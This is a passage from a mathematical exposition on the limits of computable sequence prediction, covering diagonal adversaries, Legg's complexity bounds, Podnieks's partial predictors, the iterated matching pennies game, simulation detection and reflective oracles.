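A program can carry out the whole construction, so the sequence is computable and the predictor should learn it. But the predictor gave each 0 a probability below one half, so it loses more than 1 bit at each of infinitely many 0s, which contradicts the limit on its total loss. It may still predict most of the 1s well, since the adversary only has to make it err infinitely often, not in every round as in an ordinary contrary sequence.

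Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's original argument already covers this case. Putnam's 1963 version of the computability demand required only that, for any computable pattern, one could compute a number of further confirming symbols after which the method would give the pattern's next symbol a probability above one half. It did not require a program to compute every probability. A predictor that meets the learning demand would therefore satisfy this weaker requirement even if its forecasts were only semi-computable.

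### Adding a halting oracle

The forecasts do have a still weaker property, which Sterkenburg calls limit-computability. A program can produce estimates that approach the true forecast, but they may rise and fall, and a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. One might accept all limit-computable predictors as possible methods and look for the best of them.

A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that always answers correctly whether a given program will finish on a given input. A program with access to one can compute a limit-computable forecast to any desired accuracy, such as 0.01. It goes through the successive estimates of the forecast and uses the oracle to check whether a search for a later estimate that differs from the current one by more than 0.01 would ever finish. It stops when the answer is no, because the current estimate is then within 0.01 of the forecast.

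An adversary with the same oracle can also compute the forecasts and output the symbol the predictor does not favour. If the predictor learns every sequence that ordinary programs can print, then no ordinary program can print the resulting sequence. But a program with the oracle can print it, so the predictor cannot learn every sequence that programs with its oracle can print.

A stronger oracle could determine whether programs that use the first one halt. A predictor with this stronger oracle could learn the sequences that defeated the weaker predictor, but an adversary with the same oracle could defeat the new predictor. The same happens at every higher level.

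### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Since no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, a natural next goal is to learn all the simple ones. Shane Legg studied this goal in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a predictor's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes its guesses. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

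A complex sequence can be easy to learn. If a sequence starts with a million coin tosses and contains only 0s after that, any program that generates it is likely to be very long, because the program has to contain the tosses. But a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no errors after the first million rounds.

Learning every sequence up to a given complexity is much harder. The contrary sequence of a predictor is at most a fixed amount more complex than the predictor. If this amount is 50 bits, a predictor of 900 bits cannot learn every sequence up to 950 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

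Legg also shows that a predictor of about this complexity is enough. The predictor stores the number h of programs of length n or less that print forever. In each round, it runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have printed one more symbol than the history contains. It then picks the first of these h programs whose output matches the history and guesses the next symbol that program printed. Once the history is long enough, only the programs that print forever can print that many symbols, and those that print other sequences no longer match the history.

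The number h takes about n + 1 binary digits to write down, which accounts for almost all of the predictor's complexity. No program can compute h from n for every n. If one could, a short program could replace the stored number, and the predictor's complexity would fall below the lower bound.

Some individual sequences also require a complex predictor. One such sequence is defined using all total predictors shorter than n. In each round, the next symbol is the opposite of the guess made by the predictor with the fewest errors so far, with ties broken by a fixed order. Every round therefore adds an error to the current leader. Because there are only finitely many predictors, all of their error counts grow without limit, and none of them learns the sequence.

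One predictor always guesses 0, a second always guesses 1, and a third guesses 0 first and then repeats the last symbol. If the construction breaks ties in favor of the earlier predictor in this order, it produces the sequence 101010... The first two predictors are each wrong every other round, and the third is wrong every round. Other predictors can easily learn this sequence. But when the construction uses all predictors shorter than n, the resulting sequence defeats every one of them, although its complexity is only slightly more than n. Such sequences take enormously long to compute, because one short predictor learns every sequence that a program can print within a suitable time limit.

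### What mathematicians can prove about predictors

Legg proved that these powerful predictors exist, but we may not be able to find one and prove that it works. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Legg uses a related argument by Gregory Chaitin to show that this limit applies to predictors.

Given a number n, we can write a program that goes through all proofs in a formal system one by one, looking for a proof that some particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. If it finds one, it prints the predictor and stops.

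This search program needs only the rules of the formal system, some instructions and the number n. Suppose everything except n takes 5,000 bits. If n is a million, writing it takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends. If the search succeeded, a program of little more than 5,000 bits would therefore produce a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. That is impossible, because such a predictor must have a complexity of about a million bits. So the search never succeeds, and the system contains no such proof.

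Legg states the theorem for any consistent system that can express claims about a predictor's power. His proof also assumes that any such claim the system proves is true. He estimates that reasonable formal systems can't prove these claims for n above around 1,000.

Someone could still find such a predictor by chance or experiment, and it would work. But they could not prove, within the chosen system, that it learns every sequence up to that complexity. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

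### Is the ideal still useful?

Supporters of Solomonoff's approach can accept that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence and still value his ideal predictor, which does learn them all, though no program can carry it out. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that computable sources of data include essentially any conceivable natural environment, because clear-cut rules are usually computable. On this view, it matters more that a predictor learns every computable sequence than that it is computable.

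In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg replies that this treats a substantial assumption about nature as no restriction. He cites the statistician Schervish's remark that nature need not be bound by statisticians' computational limits. And if we give up on computability anyway, a plain mixture of all computable probabilities also learns every computable sequence, without the missing probability or the programs that stop printing, so Levin's more complicated construction loses its main advantage.

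Another defence is that the Solomonoff–Levin predictor is a good compromise, since it is nearly computable and nearly the best possible. Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts. If Putnam's demands are requirements, we should conclude that no method meets them.

Solomonoff called the ideal a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. For example, a predictor could run every program of up to 1,000 symbols for a million steps each and base its forecast on those that match the history. With more time and longer programs, it would come closer to the ideal.

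But the method must at some point stop calculating and give a forecast. If a program determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies to it. If no program can determine this, the method is not practical after all.

Sterkenburg also argues that "approximate the ideal" gives very little guidance. There are infinitely many Solomonoff–Levin predictors, one for each choice of universal machine. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of machine and limits on the calculation. No computable approximation has the ideal's great merit of learning every computable sequence.

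Neth makes a related objection in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), arguing that supporters of the ideal cannot rely on two of their replies at once. They answer the complaint that the ideal is incomputable by saying that we can use computable approximations. They answer the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by saying that predictors based on different machines will converge as data accumulate. But the argument for convergence relies on the ideal's universal reach, which computable approximations lack, so two approximations may disagree forever.

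These objections count against the claim to universality more than against mixing predictors. If a program can list a set of total predictors and their weights, it can also compute their mixture, which loses at most a fixed number of bits more than any member of the set. But someone has to choose the set, and no predictor in it predicts every term of the mixture's contrary sequence with certainty. Sterkenburg advises studying that choice directly, by asking which patterns a learning method favours and what kinds of data they suit.

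## Declining to answer and staying near one half

An adversary that simulates a partial predictor may wait forever for a guess. If it does, it prints only finitely many symbols, so it never produces an infinite sequence that defeats the predictor. Putnam's proof assumes a predictor that always answers, which leaves open how much a partial predictor can learn.

Silence helps a predictor only because the adversary cannot tell it apart from a long calculation. Openly passing does not have this effect, because the adversary can detect the pass and go on to the next round. Since Belot counts a missing answer as a failure, replacing every pass with a guess of 0 never makes the predictor's record worse. The resulting predictor is total, so a program can print its contrary sequence.

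### A predictor for every computable sequence

A predictor learns a sequence if it fails only finitely often. It weakly learns one if it is silent only finitely often and its failure rate tends to zero. *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 2* (Podnieks, 1975) describes a single partial predictor that weakly learns every computable sequence.

In Belot's presentation, all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. After n symbols, the predictor runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one prints the whole history and then one more symbol, and it guesses that symbol. If no program does this, the predictor runs forever.

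Suppose program N prints the sequence. The predictor starts running program N at round n = 2ᴺ, when log₂ n reaches N. From then on it always answers, because program N always matches the history. It may still guess wrong if it finds another matching program first. But each wrong guess eliminates the program it came from, and the predictor has tried at most about log₂ n programs by round n. So it fails at most 2ᴺ + log₂ n times in n rounds.

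For N = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this is 1,024 plus about 20, or 1,044 failures.

| Program number N | Rounds n | Most failures possible | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,044 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,054 | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | no useful limit | – |
| 20 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,048,606 | 0.1% |

The predictor adds one new program each time the history doubles in length. If it added one every round, it would reach program N after N rounds, but each new program could cause a new error, and the error rate might never fall.

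The guarantee applies only in the long run, and this caution makes the start extremely slow. If we number programs in order of length, a 20-bit program has a number of about a million or more, and 2 to the power of a million has over 300,000 digits.

An adversary that must contradict every guess soon gets stuck, because each contradiction eliminates a program and the predictor adds new ones much more slowly than one per round. The adversary therefore reaches a history that no available program matches, and its simulation never ends. An adversary with a halting oracle could detect this, write a 0 and continue. The predictor would then fail in every round, but no ordinary program could print the resulting sequence.

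### Forcing errors by searching ahead

An ordinary program can still force infinitely many errors by choosing where to contradict the predictor. Suppose a partial predictor learned every computable sequence. Adding 0s forever to any history gives a computable sequence, so the predictor would eventually have to start answering on it. The adversary can run the predictor on all finite extensions of the history in parallel until one produces an answer. It then appends that extension, followed by the opposite of the guess, and repeats the process.

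For example, the predictor may be silent after 0110 but guess 1 after 011000. The adversary then writes 0110000 and searches again from there. Repeating this forever produces a computable sequence on which the predictor makes infinitely many errors, so the predictor does not learn it. Belot credits Podnieks (1974), *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 1*, with the result that even a partial predictor cannot learn every computable sequence.

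The forced errors may be very far apart, because the adversary cannot control how long the extensions are. Against the weak learner described above, forcing 30 wrong guesses takes at least 2³⁰ rounds, about a billion.

### Self-describing sequences

A partial predictor can easily predict some classes of sequences that no total predictor can. A sequence is self-describing if it starts with k 0s and then a 1, and program number k prints the whole sequence. For example, a sequence that starts 00001 is self-describing if program 4 prints it.

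One simple predictor learns them all. It guesses 0 until the first 1 appears, and that 1 is the only bit it gets wrong. It then counts the 0s before that 1 and guesses whatever the program with that number prints next.

Many such sequences exist, even though each must contain the number of the program that prints it. This follows from the recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory. If a program can compute a sequence Sₖ from any number k, then there is some number e for which program e prints Sₑ.

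For example, let Sₖ be the sequence with 1s in the prime-numbered places and 0s elsewhere, but with its first k + 1 symbols replaced by k 0s and a 1. Then for some e, program e prints Sₑ, which is self-describing. The same construction works for any computable sequence. As Belot notes, every computable sequence therefore differs from some self-describing one in only finitely many places, so self-describing sequences can be arbitrarily complex.

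The same theorem shows that every total predictor can be defeated. Let Sₖ now be k zeros, then a 1, then the opposite of the predictor's guess in every later round. Since the predictor always answers, a program can compute Sₖ from k, so by the theorem some program e prints Sₑ. This sequence is self-describing, and the predictor is wrong in every round after the first 1.

This construction fails against the partial predictor. After the first 1, that predictor guesses whatever program e prints next, so program e would have to print the opposite of its own next symbol. Instead it runs for ever without printing another symbol, so it never produces an infinite sequence.

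The partial predictor answers in every round of every self-describing sequence, and those are the sequences it has to learn. It declines to answer only after histories that no self-describing sequence begins with. Being allowed to decline there protects it from sequences built to defeat it.

Each of these sequences encodes the number of its own program in a numbering that the predictor was built to use, so one could object that the result is a coding trick. Belot grants that many results in the field depend on such tricks. But Podnieks's weak learner works without an encoded program number, and no total predictor can match it either.

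### What total predictors cannot learn

Belot measures the gap between total and partial predictors with a two-player game. The players choose a class of computable sequences, then take turns adding one or more symbols to a growing sequence. The first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence is in the class, and the second wins otherwise. The class is effectively meagre if some program can beat every opponent as the second player.

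For example, the class of sequences with only finitely many 1s is effectively meagre, because the second player can add a 1 on every turn. The class of all computable sequences is not effectively meagre, because if a program plays second and the first player adds a 0 on every turn, the resulting sequence is computable and the first player wins. Effectively meagre classes are small in the sense that a program can keep the sequence out of them whatever its opponent adds.

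If a total predictor keeps its long-run error rate below one half by some margin on every sequence in a class, that class is effectively meagre. To win the game, the second player runs the predictor and appends the opposite of each guess to the sequence until fewer than a third of the predictor's guesses have been right. If the predictor was right in each of the first 100 rounds, 201 of these symbols are enough. The second player does this on every turn, so the error rate is above two thirds at the end of each one.

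The class of self-describing sequences is not effectively meagre. If a program plays second, the first player can open with k 0s and a 1, and then add only 0s. Each k produces a computable sequence, and by the recursion theorem at least one of them is self-describing, so the first player can win by choosing such a k.

Learning with only finitely many errors is even harder for a total predictor. Jānis Bārzdiņš proved in 1972 that a total predictor can learn every sequence in a class exactly when some program can compute a list of sequences that includes the whole class. A program can make such a list from a total predictor by starting from each finite string in turn and repeatedly adding the predictor's next guess. With the majority rule, for example, the string 110 becomes 110111... Every sequence the predictor learns is on the list, because the sequence matches the guesses after the predictor's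 last error.

A predictor can give each sequence on such a list a weight and guess the symbol with more total weight behind it, so that each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks show in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* that, with suitable weights, this predictor makes at most about log₂ n errors on the nth sequence, plus smaller terms. This is far fewer than the 2ᴺ failures that Podnieks's weak learner may make before it reaches the right program. But no program can list all and only the computable sequences, so the weak learner has to search among programs that may never answer.

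Some partial predictors gain nothing from being allowed to decline to answer. Suppose a predictor has a computable list of sequences and always follows the first one that matches the history, much like the method Putnam preferred to Carnap's. If no sequence on the list matches the history so far, none will match it as it grows, so once this predictor declines to answer, it never answers again. Belot shows that no predictor of this kind can keep its error rate below one half by some margin on every computable sequence. Podnieks's weak learner can start answering again because it keeps adding new programs.

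The advantage of partial predictors also depends on the sequences being computable. Belot observes that if any infinite sequence is allowed, even a partial predictor learns only countably many, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Tolerating errors helps more in that setting, because every total predictor weakly learns uncountably many sequences.

### Forecasts near one half

A forecaster who gives probabilities seems never to need to decline to answer, since they can always answer one half. Belot studies Bayesian forecasters, who start with a prior that gives every finite string a positive probability and derive their forecasts from it by the same division as the Solomonoff–Levin predictor. If the prior is computable, a program can compute every forecast to any desired accuracy.

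A program that turns these forecasts into guesses may still run forever. If a forecast is exactly one half, the program may compute it ever more accurately and never be able to rule out that it is slightly above or below. Belot therefore counts a forecast of exactly one half as no guess, so a forecaster who always gives a forecast can still fail to make a guess.

Belot uses this to turn any partial predictor into a computable prior. To forecast after a given history, the program runs the partial predictor on that history step by step. If the predictor guesses 0 after one step, the forecast for a 0 is 0.51. If it guesses 0 after two steps, the forecast is 0.501, after three 0.5001, and so on. If the guess is 1, the forecast is the same distance below one half. If no guess ever comes, the forecast is exactly one half. After ten steps without a guess, the forecast is within 10⁻¹² of one half,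 and each further step narrows that range, so the program can compute the forecast to any accuracy without waiting for a guess.

A single computable prior can therefore favour the correct next symbol in all but a vanishing share of rounds on every computable sequence. Another prior favours the correct symbol in all but one round on each self-describing sequence. Belot calls such learning "diffident", as opposed to "confident" learning, in which the probability assigned to the correct next symbol tends to 1.

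Forecasts this close to one half do poorly by other measures. Even when they favour the right symbol in every round, they never give it a probability above 0.51, so the log loss is at least 0.97 bits per round. A gambler who trusted them would expect to gain at most two cents from a one-dollar bet at even odds. If each bet carried a five-cent fee, the gambler would decline to bet, even though every bet would win.

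A bolder prior cannot learn as much, because Belot proves that confident learning is no more powerful than learning by a total predictor. Given any computable prior, a program can construct a threshold, say between 0.5 and 0.6, that never equals any of the prior's forecasts. The program goes through all possible histories and, for each one, uses a later digit of the threshold to make it differ from the forecast. Comparing a forecast with the threshold therefore always gives an answer, so a predictor that guesses 0 when the probability of a 0 is above the threshold and 1 when it is below is total. This predictor also learns every sequence that the prior learns confidently, because the forecasts on such a sequence eventually stay close to 0 or 1.

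Forecasts that skip the region around one half do not help either. If a prior's forecasts for a 0 are always 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, a threshold of 0.6 gives a total predictor that learns everything the prior learns. More generally, suppose a computable prior learns every sequence in some class diffidently, and no total predictor learns them all. Then for every margin, the class contains a sequence on which the forecasts come within that margin of one half infinitely often.

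Suppose a forecaster may set aside a fixed share of rounds, less than half, and its confidence must approach certainty only in the others. The sequences on which a computable prior can meet this weaker demand still form an effectively meagre class.

The second drawback affects a forecaster who is certain that the sequence is computable, and who would naturally give that a probability of 1. There are only countably many computable sequences, so such a prior has to divide all its probability among individual sequences. It also gives every finite string a positive probability, so every history has at least one continuation with a positive probability of its own. On that continuation, the forecast probability of the correct next symbol tends to 1, so the forecasts eventually yield definite guesses.

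In Belot's game, the second player can search for an extension on which a guess appears, then append that extension followed by the opposite of the guessed symbol. The sequences that such a prior learns, even diffidently, therefore form an effectively meagre class, and no such class includes all the self-describing sequences. A computable prior that learns every self-describing sequence must give some probability to the sequence being uncomputable, even if the forecaster knows that it is computable.

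For weak learning, Belot leaves open whether any computable prior that gives probability 1 to computable sequences could match Podnieks's learner, but he thinks it natural to conjecture that none could.

These results matter most to people who think a rational forecaster should use everything they know and grow confident as evidence accumulates. A forecaster can do both on any computable list of sequences by spreading their prior over the list. But to learn more than total predictors can, the forecaster has to give up some confidence, and to learn a class as large as the self-describing sequences, they also have to avoid using something they know.

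### A third output and the need to act

In a comment on *An anti-inductive sequence*, a reader suggests that a good enough predictor would detect that the rule behind the sequence contains a copy of the predictor. Neither 0 nor 1 could then be right, so the reader proposes a third output for such cases. If the predictor always prints either a guess or this third symbol, "?", the adversary can detect each "?" and continue the sequence. The third output then lets the predictor pass, which is useful only if passing is penalised less than a wrong guess.

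Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, calculate how much a predictor gains from being allowed to answer "?" instead of guessing. A wrong guess adds 1 to its loss, and a "?" adds c, which is less than one half. The predictor learns the outcome either way. The strategies it is compared with must always guess.

Suppose the set contains one strategy that always guesses 0 and another that always guesses 1. The adversary contradicts every guess, and after every "?" it outputs the symbol that the better strategy guesses. If the predictor is deterministic, its regret over T rounds is at least cT/2. With c = 0.49 and T = 1,000, this lower bound is 245.

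The predictor cannot avoid this by always printing "?". The adversary can then output only 0s, which gives the predictor a loss of 490 and the strategy that always guesses 0 a loss of zero. A predictor that never prints "?" has a loss of 1,000, while the better strategy has a loss of at most 500. Mixing the two responses can reduce the regret to 245, but it still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

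The option to decline is much more valuable when the predictor also has private randomness. Neu and Zhivotovskiy give each strategy a weight that falls as it makes errors. The predictor prints "?" with a probability of twice the minority's share of the weight, and otherwise guesses with the majority. For example, if strategies with 80% of the weight favour 1, it prints "?" with probability 0.4 and otherwise guesses 1.

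With two strategies and c = 0.49, the expected regret is then at most about 17, however many rounds there are. Without the "?" output, the limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds and is about 589 after a million rounds. The expected loss from a "?" is only 0.01 lower than from a coin toss, but the predictor mostly uses it when the strategies disagree, which is when regret would otherwise build up.

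Someone who has to act may have no third option. A walker can say "?" about the rain, but will still leave home with or without an umbrella. If the walker leaves it behind when in doubt, an adversary can treat each "?" as a guess of "no rain" and send rain. A "?" remains useful only if some third action, such as declining a bet, does less than half as much harm as an error.

A predictor that gives no answer is even less useful to someone who must act. The walker could wait an hour for Podnieks's weak learner and, if no answer came, leave the umbrella at home. But a fixed limit on the number of steps, with a default guess when the limit is reached, makes the predictor total, so it again has a computable contrary sequence.

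## Out-computing the adversary and detecting a simulation

Every computable total predictor has a computable contrary sequence, but an adversary who builds that sequence by simulation must finish the predictor's calculation in each round before reversing the guess. If the predictor calculates for long enough, an adversary with a time limit cannot keep up.

### Sequences with a time limit

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence a program can print fast enough. A program is fast enough if, from some point on, it takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps in total to reach the nth symbol. The limit is generous, since a program that prints 0101... needs only a few steps per symbol.

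After n symbols, the predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs that have printed the whole history and at least one more symbol, picks the first in order of length, and guesses the symbol that this program printed next. If no program qualifies, it guesses 1. Because every run has a time limit, the predictor is total, unlike Podnieks's weak learner, which sets no limit and can run forever.

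Suppose a 20-bit program prints the sequence within the limit. Once the history is long enough, this program always qualifies. The predictor may still follow a program that comes earlier in the order, but each of those can cause only one more error, because after that its output no longer matches the history. At most about two million programs come earlier, so the errors eventually stop.

The predictor is total, so it has a computable contrary sequence, which it cannot learn. Therefore no program can print that sequence within the limit. An adversary that simulates the predictor far exceeds the limit. To guess the 21st symbol, the predictor runs about 2²¹ programs for 2²¹ steps each, or about four trillion steps, while the limit for reaching that symbol is about two million steps. Replacing 2ⁿ with a faster-growing limit gives a predictor that learns more sequences, but its contrary sequence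 takes even longer to compute.

Legg concludes that limiting only the adversary's time makes the problem trivial, because one simple predictor then learns everything. Limiting only the adversary's memory has the same effect. He suggests that a useful theory would need to limit both the predictor and the adversary, and account for how quickly the predictor learns.

### Simulating every possible opponent

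Hibbard extends Legg's result to adversaries that react to the predictor's guesses. In his game, an evader's only input is the predictor's past guesses, which the predictor can also compute. The predictor runs every evader program of length n or less on those guesses, up to a time limit, and guesses whatever the first program to reproduce the whole history outputs next. Against any evader that stays within the time limit, the predictor is right in every round from some point on.

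Reversing this predictor's output gives an evader that eventually wins every round against any predictor within the limit. The two results are compatible because each winner uses more time than it allows its opponents. Hibbard therefore describes the game as an arms race in computing resources, in which a side that can simulate all its possible opponents always wins.

He also asks whether the 2ⁿ limit excludes anything that could physically happen. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe has performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. A physical system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second, and Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter in the observable universe over an age of about ten billion years.

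Since 2ⁿ exceeds 10¹²⁰ when n is above 400, Hibbard argues that Legg's predictor can learn any sequence our universe can generate. The argument does not depend on Lloyd's exact figure, because if that figure were a million times too low, twenty more symbols would compensate.

After 400 symbols, the predictor would need about 10²⁴¹ steps to make its next guess, more than the square of Lloyd's figure. Hibbard accepts that nobody could run it and leaves open whether an efficient predictor could do the same job. The guarantee also allows any finite number of errors. A universe that performs finitely many operations prints only finitely many symbols, so the predictor could get every one of them wrong and still meet the guarantee.

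Hibbard tested the arms race on a small scale with programs that stored past play in lookup tables. Each program's table grew when the program won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the memory and kept it. But because winning added memory, an early lead would tend to grow in any case. When Hibbard made the programs choose at random more often, neither side could take all the memory.

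### The IMP game

Brand and Dowe study the "iterated matching pennies" (IMP) game, in which the matcher has a winning strategy even though both players choose from the same set of programs. Each player chooses a program before play begins. In each round, both programs receive a record of which earlier rounds matched, and each plays a 0 or a 1.

If the players may use only total programs, neither side has a lasting advantage. If the mismatcher chooses a program at random, with any probabilities, some finite list of programs covers 99% of the probability, and the matcher can store that list in its own program. The matcher copies the moves of the first program on the list until this leads to an error, then copies those of the second, and so on. If the mismatcher's program is on the list, the matcher makes only finitely many errors.

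The mismatcher can use the same method against any choice by the matcher, playing the opposite symbol each time. Each side can answer any choice by the other with one that wins almost all the time, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Brand and Dowe compare the game to a contest to name the highest number.

The matcher gains its advantage when programs may also run forever. A program plays 1 if it finishes and accepts the record, and is counted as playing 0 if it rejects the record or never finishes. The set of records that such a program accepts is called recursively enumerable.

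The matcher's winning strategy uses a list of all programs, numbered from 0. After d errors, the matcher runs program d on the record and plays its output. If the mismatcher uses program x, the matcher makes at most x errors, because after x errors it would be running the same program as its opponent.

Suppose program 0 always plays 1, program 1 runs forever, and program 2 plays 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. The mismatcher uses program 2. In round 1, the matcher runs program 0, and both players play 1. In round 2, the matcher plays 1 and the mismatcher plays 0, so the matcher moves on to program 1. In round 3, program 1 never finishes, which counts as a 0, and the mismatcher plays 1. From round 4 on, the matcher runs program 2 and matches every time.

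The mismatcher cannot reverse this strategy. If it simulates a program that never finishes, its own program never finishes either, and both players get a 0, which is a match. To avoid this, it would have to recognise that the simulated program will never finish and play 1. By Turing's result, no program can do that in every case.

The advantage therefore depends on which symbol the rules assign to a program that never finishes. Suppose the matcher's unfinished program still counts as a 0 but the mismatcher's counts as a 1, and the rules also swap the symbols for the mismatcher's finished programs. Brand and Dowe's results imply that the mismatcher then wins, because it can copy the matcher's calculation and produce the opposite symbol.

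Nobody could referee the game in general either, since the referee would have to know which programs will never finish. This knowledge is useful to the players, and a player that can see its own past symbols can get it. It can run any program in one round and check the record in the next to see whether that program ever finished.

With three such rounds, the player can find out how many of seven programs finish. It first asks whether at least four do, then narrows the range with two more questions. It then runs all seven until that many have finished, at which point it knows the others never will. Ten rounds are enough for 1,023 programs.

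Brand and Dowe use this method against fixed sequences in which the nth symbol is 1 exactly when a certain program never finishes on input n. The record in their game contains only matches and mismatches, so the matcher must first guess a few of the opponent's symbols at random to work out its own. A program that guesses these symbols at random, and tries again whenever it fails, can learn every such sequence with probability 1, while every deterministic program fails on at least one.

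The matcher's success is consistent with the result that even a partial predictor cannot learn every computable sequence. An unfinished calculation counts as a failure in that result, but in the IMP game it counts as a guess of 0, which may be right.

### Telling a simulation from the real round

To simulate a predictor, an adversary needs the predictor's code, the inputs it will receive in the real round, and enough time to finish the simulation before choosing a symbol. If the predictor out-computes the adversary, the adversary can't finish in time. A predictor might instead try to detect when it is being simulated and give a misleading answer then.

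A deterministic predictor cannot distinguish the adversary's simulation from the real round if its inputs are identical in both. Its code and inputs determine every step, including any check for a simulation. If the check returns "simulation" in the adversary's copy, it also returns "simulation" in the real round, and the predictor makes the same guess.

The inputs must therefore differ, but a difference alone is not enough. Suppose a referee supplies a password in the real round. The predictor follows the majority rule if it receives the correct password and reverses that rule's guess otherwise. An adversary who runs the code without the password gets the reversed guess. If the adversary then outputs the opposite of that guess, it produces the symbol that the predictor guesses in the real round.

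The trick works only on an adversary who runs the code without reading it. Anyone who reads it can delete the password check and run the majority rule directly. The missing input protects the predictor only if it changes the guess in a way the adversary cannot work out.

The same applies to a clock. If every round starts at noon, an adversary who runs the simulation at eleven can set the simulated clock to noon. But if the guess depends on the thousandth of a second at which the predictor reads the clock, the adversary may be unable to supply the right reading in advance, so the last digit works much like a random bit.

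To see how much a secret input can help, suppose the predictor stores a bit that the adversary cannot see. The predictor follows the majority rule if the bit is 0 and reverses the rule's guess if the bit is 1. Here the bit is 1, but the adversary starts by assuming it is 0.

| Round | History | Bit the adversary assumes | Simulated guess | Symbol | Real guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
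| 1 | empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong |

The predictor gets the first round right because the simulation used the wrong bit. But its guess then becomes public and reveals the bit, so the adversary can simulate the predictor exactly from the second round on. The sequence continues with 1s, and the predictor guesses 0 every time.

A longer secret protects the predictor for more rounds, but not indefinitely. In each round, the adversary can run the predictor with every secret that still fits the published guesses, then output the opposite of the more common result. If the predictor is right, its secret was among those giving the less common result, so the adversary can rule out at least half of the remaining secrets. A predictor with a k-bit secret can therefore make at most k right guesses, however it uses the secret.

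This attack requires enough computing power to try every possible secret. With a 128-bit secret, the first round alone would take about 3 × 10³⁸ runs. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate is that all human-made computers had performed 2 × 10³¹ operations by about 2001. A program can stretch a short secret into a long string of random-looking bits, which protects the predictor as long as the adversary has no quicker way to work them out than trying every secret. Hibbard notes that a predictor making such pseudo-random choices still loses to an opponent with a large enough computing advantage. If the predictor instead tosses a fresh coin in every round, the adversary has no stored secret to discover.

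### Defences against a stronger modeller

People also face opponents who can predict them, though there may be no code to read. Habryka's LessWrong post *Diagonalization* (2025) considers an extreme case in which a stronger agent can easily predict everything a weaker one will do. The stronger agent can then treat the weaker one as part of the environment and search for whatever action gets the response it wants.

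Habryka argues that in practice the stronger agent has to gather information about how the weaker one works, draw predictions from the resulting model, and find inputs that reliably produce the desired behaviour. The weaker agent can make each step harder. It can remove the adversary from its surroundings to limit what the adversary learns, act erratically so that predicting its behaviour takes more samples, and ignore channels the adversary controls so that useful inputs are harder to find.

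These defences are much weaker in the prediction game, where the adversary may already have the code. A predictor that ignores the history produces a fixed series of guesses, which the adversary can compute before play begins. Erratic behaviour hinders an adversary that has to learn from samples, but not one that can copy the program. Hiding information from the adversary helps only while the information stays hidden and affects the guess.

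A comment on the post makes a similar objection. It distinguishes erratic behaviour from randomising with a hidden source, which can guarantee a result even in the worst case. Someone trying to surprise an opponent who has fully modelled them may do exactly what the opponent wanted. In reply, Habryka accepts the distinction and agrees that erratic behaviour backfires in this case.

The commenter suggests that a fully modelled person should instead do as little as possible and stick to established procedures. This works against an adversary who wants a particular harmful action, such as a fraudster who needs a clerk to break the rules. In the prediction game, however, the adversary only wants the guess to be wrong, and a predictor that always guesses 0 will lose every round to a sequence of 1s.

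Another comment objects that two agents can reason about each other, and about each other's predictions, without one being larger and containing the other. The difficulty arises only when one of them uses the prediction to do the opposite of what was predicted.

### A predictor that finds its own copy

The reader who commented on *An anti-inductive sequence* proposed giving the predictor a third output to use when it finds a copy of itself in the rule for the next symbol. Without it, the predictor has to guess 0 or 1, and the rule makes either guess wrong.

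The reversal causes the problem, not the copy. If the rule output whatever the predictor guessed, a guess of either 0 or 1 would be correct. Because the rule reverses the guess, a correct guess would have to equal its own opposite, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

Forecasting a probability does not solve this, because the adversary in the game chooses its symbol with certainty, even after a forecast of exactly one half, so no forecast equals the true probability of the next symbol. A forecast of one half would be exactly right if the adversary instead output a 1 with probability 1 − p whenever the predictor gave 1 a probability of p.

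The same difficulty arises when two players try to predict each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider matching pennies between two programs that each have the other's code. If each program runs the other to predict its move, neither finishes. A halting oracle would not solve this, because it can answer questions about ordinary programs but not, in general, about programs that use the oracle.

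### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues propose a different kind of oracle, called a reflective oracle, that can answer questions about programs that consult it. These programs may also toss coins. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

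A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

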